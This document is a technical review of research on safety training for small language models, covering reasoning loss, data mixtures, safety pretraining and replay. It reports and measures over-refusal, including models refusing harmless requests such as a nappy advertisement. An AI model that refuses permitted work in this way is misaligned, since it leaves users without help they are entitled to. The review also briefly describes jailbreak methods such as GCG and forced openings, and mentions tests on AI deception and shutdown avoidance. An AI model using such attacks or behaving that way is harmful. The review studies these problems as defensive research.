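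The table shows the results for s1.1-7B. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and answered 38.3% of harmful prompts safely. R1-ACT is a third set of safety examples that include reasoning.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
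| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal dataset recovered 30 points, though the model still finished 9 points below its starting score. At 32 billion parameters, rewriting it cut the loss from 21 points to 8, but the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak also fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

Rewriting may help partly by making the chains longer, as well as by making their wording familiar. A model asked to restate a fixed one-line chain will probably write something longer and more varied, and training on that would teach it to keep reasoning. STAR-1's chains were already long, and rewriting them recovered only 3 points. The tests also stopped each answer at 5,000 tokens. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen chat model of its size, which suggests that many of its chains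 reached the limit. Some of the measured changes could therefore reflect the length of the chains.

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that safety training teaches a good deal of irrelevant style. In the method it studies, a copy of the model with instructions to refuse guides the original token by token. About 8% of the tokens carried 80% of the training signal, and roughly half of the signal in those tokens concerned things like function words and punctuation. Training only on the safety-related tokens, about 2% of the total, preserved reasoning better than training on all tokens.

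Xie and colleagues also found that increasing the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600 lowered reasoning accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second series, which used 600 examples throughout, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. The model trained on 600 original examples scored 16.4% in the first series and 29.0% in the second, so the tests or the runs must have differed, but both effects are much larger than this difference.

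Very few examples were enough to produce refusals. Training s1.1-7B on ten examples from STAR-1 raised its share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.2%, and training it on ten from DirectRefusal raised the share to 89.3%. But the trained models had not learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The original model answered every harmless XSTest prompt, while the STAR-1 version answered only 30.2% and the DirectRefusal version 51.8%. This fits the theory that safety training mainly changes how an answer opens. The theory also predicts little loss of ability, but this did not hold for these models once the dataset grew.

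### SAVeR²: scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, rely mostly on reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Their method has three steps:

1. The model trains for one pass on 100 harmful prompts with reasoned refusals from a stronger model.
2. It answers a large pool of harmful prompts and ordinary reasoning problems several times each. The team then selects mainly prompts of middling difficulty for that particular model.
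3. During reinforcement learning, the model writes four answers to each selected prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

An answer to a harmful prompt gets four scores, which measure whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether the answer avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and how useful the answer is. The training also includes mathematics and code, and a projection step removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with them.

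Sun, Liu and colleagues call all these rewards verifiable. The term fits mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, better than safety, where GPT-4o assigns the scores. GPT-4o's scores matched those of human raters 90% to 94% of the time.

The next table gives results, in percent, for three R1-Distill models. The general average covers AIME, MATH-500, HumanEval, MMLU and LiveCodeBench (166 programming problems).

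| Parameters | Training prompts | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | Reasoning correctly identifies the risk | General average | General average after STAR-1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1,000 | 56.0 → 98.0 | 11.0 → 30.6 | 45.9 → 47.4 | 43.5 |
| 7 billion | 2,000 | 53.2 → 98.4 | 24.6 → 77.9 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 61.5 |
| 14 billion | 3,000 | 56.0 → 100 | 38.4 → 76.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 68.7 |

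Sun, Liu and colleagues say that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The average scores nearly support this, but they combine gains on some benchmarks with losses on others. At 1.5 billion parameters, most of the gain comes from the model solving 11 more HumanEval problems, while its MATH-500 score fell by 2.0 points and its MMLU score by 1.4. At 7 billion, the model solved ten fewer LiveCodeBench problems. Leaving out the projection step lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 2.5 points and its LiveCodeBench score by 1.2, which is weak evidence that the step matters.

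Over-refusal was a larger problem. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table appears from its safety scores to be the version that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts across three tests, up from 4.7% before training. Rewarding helpful answers to harmless prompts that look harmful reduced the refusal rate to 22.3%, but the average share of safe answers on two tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

### How much carries over to 1.5 billion parameters

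The losses of 31 and 39 points after DirectRefusal came from s1 models trained on one-line refusals at a high learning rate. They show that this recipe can do serious harm, but they give little indication of what a 1.5-billion-parameter model would lose, because none of these studies tried the recipe at that size. With gentler training on STAR-1, a model of that size lost 1.2 points in the original study and 2.5 in the tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues, where the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models lost 4.0 and 4.7.

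Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, came closest to isolating the effect of size. They used LoRA to train four sizes of Qwen3 and three R1-Distill models on the same datasets. They also tested their method, ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own answers. The model writes reasoned refusals after a hidden instruction to refuse, and answers harmless prompts as usual. A safety classifier removes unsafe answers before training. The table gives the change, in points, in each model's average score on AIME, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA.

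| Model | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −4.3 | −5.1 | −3.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.9 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.6 | +3.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B | −1.5 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | −4.7 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −0.1 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest model lost the most on every dataset. The gains at 8 billion parameters are less convincing because they come largely from GPQA, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored below the 4-billion-parameter one before safety training. The R1-Distill models show no such trend with size.

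R1-Distill-1.5B lost little reasoning ability after LoRA training on STAR-1, partly because it learned little from the training. It still gave harmful answers to 77.0% of the StrongREJECT questions, down from 82.1%. When Wang, Tu and colleagues trained all the weights on the same examples, the rate fell from about 82% to 7%. A developer who sees no loss of reasoning after LoRA training therefore has reason to check whether the model has become safer.

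Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that a small model needs data that suits it. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on refusals and ordinary answers written by R1-Distill-1.5B, its reasoning average fell by 22.6 points. R1-Distill-1.5B started only 11 points behind Qwen3-1.7B, so copying a weaker reasoner can't account for the whole loss. But a mismatch in style doesn't always do harm, since training on STAR-1, which R1 wrote, did not lower Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning performance. The choice of teacher also mattered in the EASE trials, where the largest teacher did not produce the best results.

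A small model may give safe answers even when its reasoning is poor. After SAVeR² training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 95.8% of the prompts on a risk-awareness test safely, but its reasoning correctly identified the risk in only 30.6% of them. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning correctly identified the risk in 77.9%.

The clearest disadvantage of small size is over-refusal. After DirectRefusal training, the Qwen3 models refused 83.6% of harmless XSTest prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 61.6% at 1.7 billion, 32.0% at 4 billion and 37.6% at 8 billion. Before training, none refused more than 5.2%. Despite refusing more, the smaller models remained less safe, with harmful answers to 43.9% of HarmBench prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 24.4% at 8 billion.

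## Trials of what to mix with the safety data

The smallest Qwen3 models began to refuse most harmless XSTest prompts after training on DirectRefusal, which contains only harmful questions. A developer can try to prevent this by adding other material to the safety data, which means deciding what share of the mixture should be refusals, whether the refusals should give reasons, and how many jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to include. The developer also has to choose whether to use the safety data in a separate last stage, among the general instruction data, or as early as pretraining. The most detailed trial of the ingredients used a 7-billion-parameter model, while trials at 1 to 2 billion parameters tested the share of safety data and its use in pretraining.

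### Four kinds of prompt

In 2024, public safety datasets contained few realistic jailbreaks. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, extracted about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and used them to rewrite plain requests. Their dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with answers:

- 50,050 direct harmful requests, with refusals
- 82,728 harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks, with refusals
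- 50,050 harmless look-alikes, such as a question about eliminating bacteria from raw sushi, with helpful answers
- 78,706 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, with helpful answers

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples plus 50,000 of each kind, then repeated the training with some kinds left out. In the table, MT-Bench is a score out of 10 for conversation, and the other figures are percentages.

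| Safety data added | ASR, direct requests (HarmBench) | ASR, jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | XSTest harmless prompts refused | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 5.84 | 75.9 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 6.29 | 74.6 |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 | 6.06 | 73.9 |
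| Both direct kinds | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 6.21 | 72.4 |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 6.08 | 74.5 |
| Both jailbreak-style kinds | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 6.16 | 72.6 |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 | 6.15 | 73.5 |

Adding harmless jailbreak-style prompts to the training data reduced over-refusal the most. The model trained on both kinds of harmful prompt refused 136 of 250 harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the one trained on all four kinds of prompt refused 4. If jailbreak wording appears only in training prompts that the model must refuse, the model apparently learns to refuse prompts because of that wording.

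The ordinary look-alikes had a much smaller effect. When the safety data contained only direct harmful requests, the model refused 26 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. Adding look-alikes reduced this to 16, a difference that could be due to chance. However, this model was also trained on 300,000 general examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Lu and colleagues found over-refusing had only 20,000, so look-alikes may matter more in a small mixture.

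Training on direct requests hardly protected the model against the dataset's jailbreaks, and training on jailbreaks alone left it answering 21% to 32% of direct harmful requests, so a developer needs both types of data. General scores changed little. With all four kinds of data, the MT-Bench score rose by 0.45 and the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 1.3 points.

In a separate series of trials, Jiang and colleagues mixed 150,000 general examples with different amounts of WildJailbreak. The first 2,000 safety examples improved the model a great deal. It needed far more, up to 60,000 (29% of the mixture), to score above 95% on a measure that combined refusing harmful prompts with answering harmless ones.

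The trial's general dataset already contained refusals, some of which began by declining and then complied, so the team removed every refusal before adding their own. They also tried older public safety data, including preference datasets from which they kept only the preferred answers, though even a preferred answer can be a bad example to copy. The model trained on that data answered 66.0% of direct harmful requests, more than the model with no safety data.

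### The share of refusals in a small model's training

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the share of safety data used to fine-tune a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. They drew sets of 100,000 examples from Tülu 3, an open instruction dataset, and replaced more and more of the ordinary examples with refusals. They measured how often each model refused harmless XSTest prompts.

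| Safety share | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 63% | 74% | 79% | 81% | 84% | 86% | 82% | 81% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

The first 10% of refusals raised over-refusal by 11 points, more than any later step. Between 30% and 80% refusals, the over-refusal rate stayed within 5 points, which could be random variation on 250 prompts. These results suggest that lowering the safety share from 60% to 40% would do little to reduce over-refusal, while lowering it from 20% to almost nothing would help.

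The upward trend is more believable than the individual rates, which are doubtful. A model given no refusals in this training should not refuse 63% of harmless prompts, unless it started from a version that had already had safety training. The study's main results also imply a rate of about 49% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the whole Tülu 3 mixture, of which roughly 11% is safety data, but the table gives 74% at nearly the same share.

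Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied how much general data they added to a separate safety stage. They first trained their 1.72-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model on 291,223 ordinary instructions, then taught it safety with SFT and LoRA, using general data for 10% to 60% of the second stage. Over-refusal did not fall steadily as the general share rose. They place the knee of the curve, usually the point beyond which adding more brings little benefit, at 40% to 50%.

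This trial is the closest match to the developer's situation, in which a finished small model gets safety training last, but its measurement of over-refusal is rough. The final over-refusal test had 184 prompts, so two rates near 10% must differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The final model was clearly safe. On 218 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its safety score started at 94.1%, above the intervals of all four Portuguese models in the comparison.

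Menezes and colleagues switched to SFT after three attempts with DPO failed to stop their models from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model ranked every preferred answer above the rejected one by the training measure, but the answers it generated did not change. This can happen when a refusal becomes more likely than a particular harmful answer but both remain too unlikely for the model to generate. Guan and colleagues succeeded with DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but that model already refused most direct requests. SFT is probably the better first step for a model that rarely refuses.

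Li, Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mixes of 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples designed to prevent over-refusal. They chose 1,200 of each, partly because the set was small and evenly balanced. Equal numbers are therefore a reasonable starting point, but this trial does not show that they are the best ratio for other models.

The quality of the added safety examples can matter more than their share of the training data. *DataRx* varied that share while training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and adding more examples from one noisy dataset made the models less safe.

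### Uniform refusals and explained ones

Liu, Zhou and colleagues blame false refusals on repetitive safety answers. They compared about 100,000 answers from each of three safety datasets with 100,000 ordinary ones. In the ordinary answers, 20.5% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 4.8% in WildJailbreak, 10.3% in the safety part of Tülu 3 and 15.2% in WildGuardMix. A model can lower its training loss on such data by memorising a few phrases, without learning much about which prompts call for them.

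The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because several of the most common phrases in the ordinary answers are Spanish, and mixing languages raises the count of distinct sequences. The trial of safety shares also doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because every extra refusal replaced an ordinary answer. To isolate it, researchers would have to keep the safety share fixed and vary only the wording of the refusals.

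Liu, Zhou and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in the activations that each layer of the model passes to the next. They found the few directions along which these activations varied most. As the share of safety data rose from 0% to 100%, the similarity between one of these directions and its counterpart in the model trained without safety data fell from 1.0 to 0.75. They then added a term to the training loss to stabilise the directions. With this term, the 1-billion-parameter model's false refusals on XSTest fell from 49% to 14%, while its MMLU score stayed at 42% and its GSM8K score rose from 50% to 51%. Results at 8 billion parameters were similar.

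That is a large improvement with no apparent drawback, but the new term is described in the text as penalizing variance concentrated in a few directions, while the printed formula rewards it. Anyone who wants to use the method should check the published code first.

A simpler remedy is to change the answers in the safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a safe answer into a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. It compares models trained on the statements alone, the rationales alone and both together, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. Models trained on rationales alone refused the fewest harmless prompts at every dataset size.

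A rationale has to mention the particular danger, so it varies from prompt to prompt and gives the model less stock phrasing to repeat. Adding the refusal statement back increased false refusals, which suggests that the stock opening causes some of them. However, a model that explains why a request is dangerous without plainly declining might then answer it, so a developer who trains on rationales alone should check the attack success rate as well as over-refusal.

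### Safety data during pretraining

A company that trains its own small model can add safety data much earlier. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web pages, code and mathematics, with a total training budget of 600 billion tokens. They used automatic classifiers to rate each web page for harm from 0 to 5, then prepared four kinds of data:

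1. Filtered data kept only the pages with a score of 0.
2. Rephrased data came from pages with scores of 1 to 3, which an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote to keep the facts and explain the dangers. A page about a lynching, for instance, became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism.
3. Refusal data turned the worst pages, those with scores of 4 and 5, into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why.
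4. Moral education data rewrote those dialogues as articles.

The baseline model was pretrained on the raw web pages and received safety data only afterward. Its later training combined 200,000 ordinary conversations with WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and refusals made up about 10% of the total. The other models went through the same later training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the pretraining data.

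Right after that stage, every model gave almost no harmful answers on four standard sets of requests. The models differed only after the team fine-tuned them once more, on GSM8K. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after this extra step and the general scores, in percent. Each row from the third on adds to the one above.

| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K training | Average of nine benchmarks | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
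|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38.8 | 42.8 | 35.2 | 7.0 |
| Filtered pages only | 43.8 | 42.7 | 34.6 | 5.7 |
| Plus rephrased pages | 33.6 | 43.5 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | | | |
| Plus moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 | 33.3 | 4.7 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, perhaps because a model trained without harmful material does not learn to recognise it. The refusal dialogues and articles helped most. The team reduced the attack success rate further, to about 8%, by also inserting a warning marker at random places in harmful pages. When the trained model generates an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam drops continuations likely to produce the marker.

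The average benchmark score hardly changed, but it is not very sensitive to a loss because all four models scored close to chance on two of the tests, with 27% to 29% on MMLU and 19% to 21% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. The best evidence of a loss is on GSM8K, where the model trained with all the safety data solved about 30 fewer problems than the baseline, a difference of roughly 2.5 standard errors. With only one training run per dataset, ordinary variation between runs could also explain this difference.

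In these results, the advantage over adding safety data at the end is that the model's safety survives later changes better. The results show no advantage for someone who will release the model without further training and cares only about direct requests.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) then varied the starting point. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only filtered pages until they added the other safety data, which they did from the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2%, 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1%, respectively, so more safety data did not mean lower scores. The TriviaQA score was highest, at 12.7%, when the safety data was added from the start, compared with 6.0% when the model saw only filtered pages. The rewritten pages may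 have supplied facts that filtering removed.

With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started receiving the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With SafeBeam, the safest were those that received it from the start. Sam and colleagues also found that models given the safety data earlier complied with more of the everyday requests.

### A reply about refusals of harmless requests

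Maini and colleagues released their model as SafeLM. They tested over-refusal with 300 harmless questions on sensitive subjects and concluded that safety pretraining had not made it worse. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested SafeLM on 300 everyday requests and reached a less favourable conclusion. A judge model rated 88.7% of SafeLM's answers as helpful, compared with 93.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter baseline they had trained themselves.

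Some of the refusals were absurd. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, calling the style culturally inappropriate for the trip. It also refused to write an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children.

The gap was wider on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. SafeLM scored 13.1% and the baseline 27.4%. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this gap to severe over-refusal. For refusals to explain all of it, SafeLM would have to refuse about half of the prompts it could otherwise answer correctly, far more than its refusal rate on everyday requests suggests. The two models were also trained on different instruction data after pretraining, and the baseline's data may have been better training for instructions of this kind.

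The difference in later training also makes it hard to attribute SafeLM's refusals of harmless requests to safety pretraining. The team that made SafeLM had compared models with identical later training and found no increase in such refusals, and Sam and colleagues found that earlier safety data was associated with better compliance. SafeLM's later training, in which refusals made up about a tenth of the data, is at least as likely a cause. SafeLM also had the highest average of the models in the reply on six tests of knowledge and common sense, 51.7% against 47.6%, but its pretraining used six times as much text.

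### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues argue that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts, so cleaning the data is not enough. They showed this in an artificial world of invented drugs and health effects. A 135-million-parameter model learned which drug causes which effect but never saw a harmful request answered. When an attacker supplied the first word of an answer, the model still named a harmful drug in 30.6% of cases. Removing every mention of harmful effects almost eliminated these answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

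Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, leaves the text in place and adds short judgements to it:

1. A program divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words, normally at the ends of sentences.
2. A 600-million-parameter classifier labels each segment as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence.
3. The program inserts the label after the segment. After an unsafe label, it also inserts the marker that ends a text, so the model learns to stop there.
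4. The instruction data gets the same treatment, with one extra label for the user's prompt at the start of each answer.

After training, the model writes these labels as it answers and stops when it labels its own text unsafe. This addresses the weakness Qi and colleagues described, because refusal no longer depends on the model's opening words.

The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and tested two kinds of attack on them. A forced opening supplies the first 20 characters of a harmful answer for the model to continue. GCG automatically searches for a string of odd text that makes the model comply when added to a request. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with.

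| Where the labels appeared in training | Forced opening | GCG, DirectHarm4 prompts | GCG, AdvBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Later fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Adding the labels only during fine-tuning produced more than 80% of the improvement on each test. A developer who starts from a finished model can therefore get most of the benefit by changing the instruction data, without the expense of repeating the pretraining. Pretraining with the labels still helped the model recognise harmful text. It caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model given labels only in fine-tuning, but raised slightly more false alarms.

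General ability fell only slightly with the labels, from an average of 47.6% to 46.8% on six tests of knowledge and common sense. IFEval rose from 27.4% to 28.1%, and the share of answers to everyday requests that the judge rated as helpful rose from 93.7% to 96.0%. The method also gave the lowest attack rates at 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. Li, Tang and colleagues assume that a provider controls the running model, which is the main reservation for a phone model because anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain it or remove the labels.

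### Documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining can also influence how a model behaves when its own interests seem to conflict with its instructions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on text that included about 1% invented articles, stories and papers in which AI systems face such conflicts and behave well. On multiple-choice questions about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9% before any further training.

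Models trained on the documents scored slightly lower on average, but the drop varied by benchmark. After identical later training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven benchmarks, the model with the documents throughout pretraining averaged 45%, and two versions that received them only near the end averaged 47%. Tice and colleagues describe MMLU as largely stable, but in both late versions it fell from 53% to 47%, far more than the choice of questions could explain. Part of that drop may be random variation between runs, which they could not afford to repeat.

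One of the late versions needed only a billion tokens of extra training, half of them from the new documents. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take hours on one data-centre graphics processor. But the documents concern an AI system's own conduct, and the trial does not show that they teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so a developer would use them in addition to safety examples. The effect on benchmark performance could also be different in a model a quarter of the size of the one tested.

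### An example mixture for a 1.5-billion-parameter model

A developer who adds a separate SFT safety stage to a finished chat model could use a mixture of 10,000 examples, with the same proportions as the largest WildJailbreak trial at one-fiftieth of its size. The last column gives the size of the models tested in the trials that support each choice.

| Part of the mixture | Examples | Answers | Models behind the choice |
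|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 1,000 | Refusals with reasons | 7 and 8 billion |
| Harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks | 1,000 | Refusals with reasons | 7 billion, and 1.5 to 3 billion in EASE |
| Harmless look-alikes | 1,000 | Helpful answers | 7 and 8 billion |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak style | 1,000 | Helpful answers | 7 billion |
| Ordinary requests | 6,000 | Helpful answers | 1 and 1.7 billion for the share, 7 billion for the exact figure |

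The first four parts work best as matched sets. If the direct request is for an email that tricks someone into revealing a bank password, the jailbreak could put the same request in a story about a novelist. The look-alike could ask how to recognise such an email, and the harmless jailbreak-style prompt could use the same novelist to ask for a scene where a character spots one. The model then can't succeed by reacting to the subject or the story alone.

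Refusals make up 20% of the examples but less of the training signal, because they are usually shorter than ordinary answers. If a refusal averages 100 tokens and a helpful answer 300, refusals account for about 8% of the answer tokens. If a refusal is a single line of 20 tokens, the share falls below 2%. Two mixtures with the same share of safety examples can therefore train a model quite differently, depending on how long the answers are and whether the software averages the loss over tokens or over examples.

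Evidence from small models supports including a large amount of general data and keeping the share of refusals low, but it is less clear exactly how much general data is needed. Menezes and colleagues found that the benefit of adding more began to level off at 40% to 50% of the mix, which would be about 2,700 to 4,000 general requests alongside the other 4,000 examples. EASE's calibration mix, which worked for models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, was 41% general requests. The developer could train one copy with 3,000 general requests and another with 6,000, and keep the smaller set if the scores match.

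The evidence for including harmless look-alikes comes almost entirely from larger models, although over-refusal is worst in small ones. To test the look-alikes at 1.5 billion parameters, the developer could train another copy of the model with 2,000 more ordinary requests in place of both kinds of look-alike, keeping the number of refusals and the length of the mixture the same. If the two copies refuse the same number of prompts from XSTest and from WildJailbreak's 250 harmless test prompts, writing look-alikes is unnecessary for that model.

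## Trials of replay, penalties and restricted updates

Even well-chosen safety data can reduce a model's general ability. Developers can also limit the damage by changing the training procedure, such as by replaying earlier training data, penalising changes to the model or restricting the direction of weight updates. Most of the evidence for small models comes from ordinary tasks such as writing headlines, while the trials on safety training mostly used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

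### One objective with three terms

Many of the methods minimise some version of the same objective:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

- $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, here the SFT or DPO loss on the safety data.
- $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the loss on examples of what the model could already do, usually the negative log-probability of each next token in older text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. Adding more old text to each batch has a similar effect.
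- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL penalty, which compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model just before training. The weight $\beta$ sets its strength.

If the reference model refuses a prompt 10% of the time and the trained model refuses it 90% of the time, the KL divergence over the two outcomes, refusing and answering, is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$. The penalty opposes this change both when the prompt is harmful and the developer wants more refusals, and when the prompt is harmless and refusing it is over-refusal. The choice of text on which to compute the penalty therefore matters as much as the penalty's strength.

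A weight penalty replaces the KL term with the distance between the old and new weights. It is simpler, but it penalizes changes to weights that affect nothing as heavily as changes to weights that arithmetic depends on.

### The pretraining mix in InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with only the reward and the KL penalty lowered scores on HellaSwag, French-to-English translation and two reading comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP. The team then added updates that raised the probability of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. These updates made the drops smaller on every test and lifted the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, although reading and translation scores stayed below GPT-3's. They barely changed labelers' preferences between answers.

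Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the two reading scores. The reason may be that the penalty covered only answers to customers' prompts, so it did not directly constrain what the model did with other text. The choice of the SFT model as the reference is a less likely cause. That model might already have lost some reading skill, but using GPT-3 as the reference gave similar results.

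During training, the labelers put helpfulness first even when a request was potentially harmful, so the result isn't evidence about refusals. The method also required GPT-3's pretraining data, which OpenAI had. Someone who downloads a small open-weight model seldom has that model's pretraining data.

### Many remedies on one 3-billion-parameter model

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, ran a broader comparison with OpenLLaMA-3B, which has public pretraining data. They trained the model to follow instructions, then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answers that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading comprehension and translation steadily worsened, while scores on common-sense questions rose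 at first and then fell.

They tried several ways to reduce these losses:

- early stopping, which keeps a copy of the model from an earlier round
- penalties on the absolute or squared change in the weights
- LoRA instead of full training
- distillation, which penalises differences between the old and new output probabilities, much like a KL penalty
- replay of pretraining text, up to four times as much as the alignment data
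- weight averaging, which blends the models from before and after alignment training

All of these methods reduced the alignment tax, but they generally gave up some reward as well. Weight averaging had a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods. Replay beat it on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. OpenLLaMA-3B's pretraining data contains 1.2 trillion tokens, so even the largest replay set may have had few examples of some skills. In a separate trial with reinforcement learning, weight averaging also beat KL penalties at three strengths.

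Averaging takes one line of arithmetic after training has finished:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights before and after alignment training, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If a weight went from 0.50 to 0.60, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 gives 0.52.

The curvature of the losses may explain why averaging the old and new weights can work well. If the general loss grows with the square of the distance from the old weights, and the alignment loss grows with the square of the distance from the new ones, a model halfway between them has only a quarter of the new model's increase in general loss and keeps three quarters of its alignment gain. Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the two models rely on partly different features and the average can draw on both. They expected averaging to help most in the early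 layers, which many tasks share. When they averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved.

This led to a variant with a separate ratio for each third of the layers, which gave a slightly better trade-off. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, the variant raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. Splitting the layers into six or nine groups worked slightly worse than using three.

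Lin and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. Under the printed formula, that value keeps only a fifth of the change in the weights, and this blend would keep 36% of the alignment gain in the simple curvature model. If 0.2 were instead the share of the old weights, the blend would keep 96% of the gain and remove about a third of the tax, which fits their description better. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by testing several values, since blending needs no further training.

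The reward in this trial combined helpfulness and harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether averaging weakens refusals in particular.

### Replay with a stand-in for the original data

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, looked for a form of replay that works when the original data is unavailable. They mixed text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, into the training, assuming that it resembles much of what any language model saw in pretraining. They also added a KL penalty, computed on the new task's examples.

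The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models of four sizes with LoRA. The five tasks were simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining why two sentences are unrelated and writing headlines. Each task had 1,000 training examples, so one pass took 125 steps. The team measured general ability as the average score on six tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and IFEval. They measured learning as the rise in a score for how closely the model's answers match the reference answers, which started at about 81.

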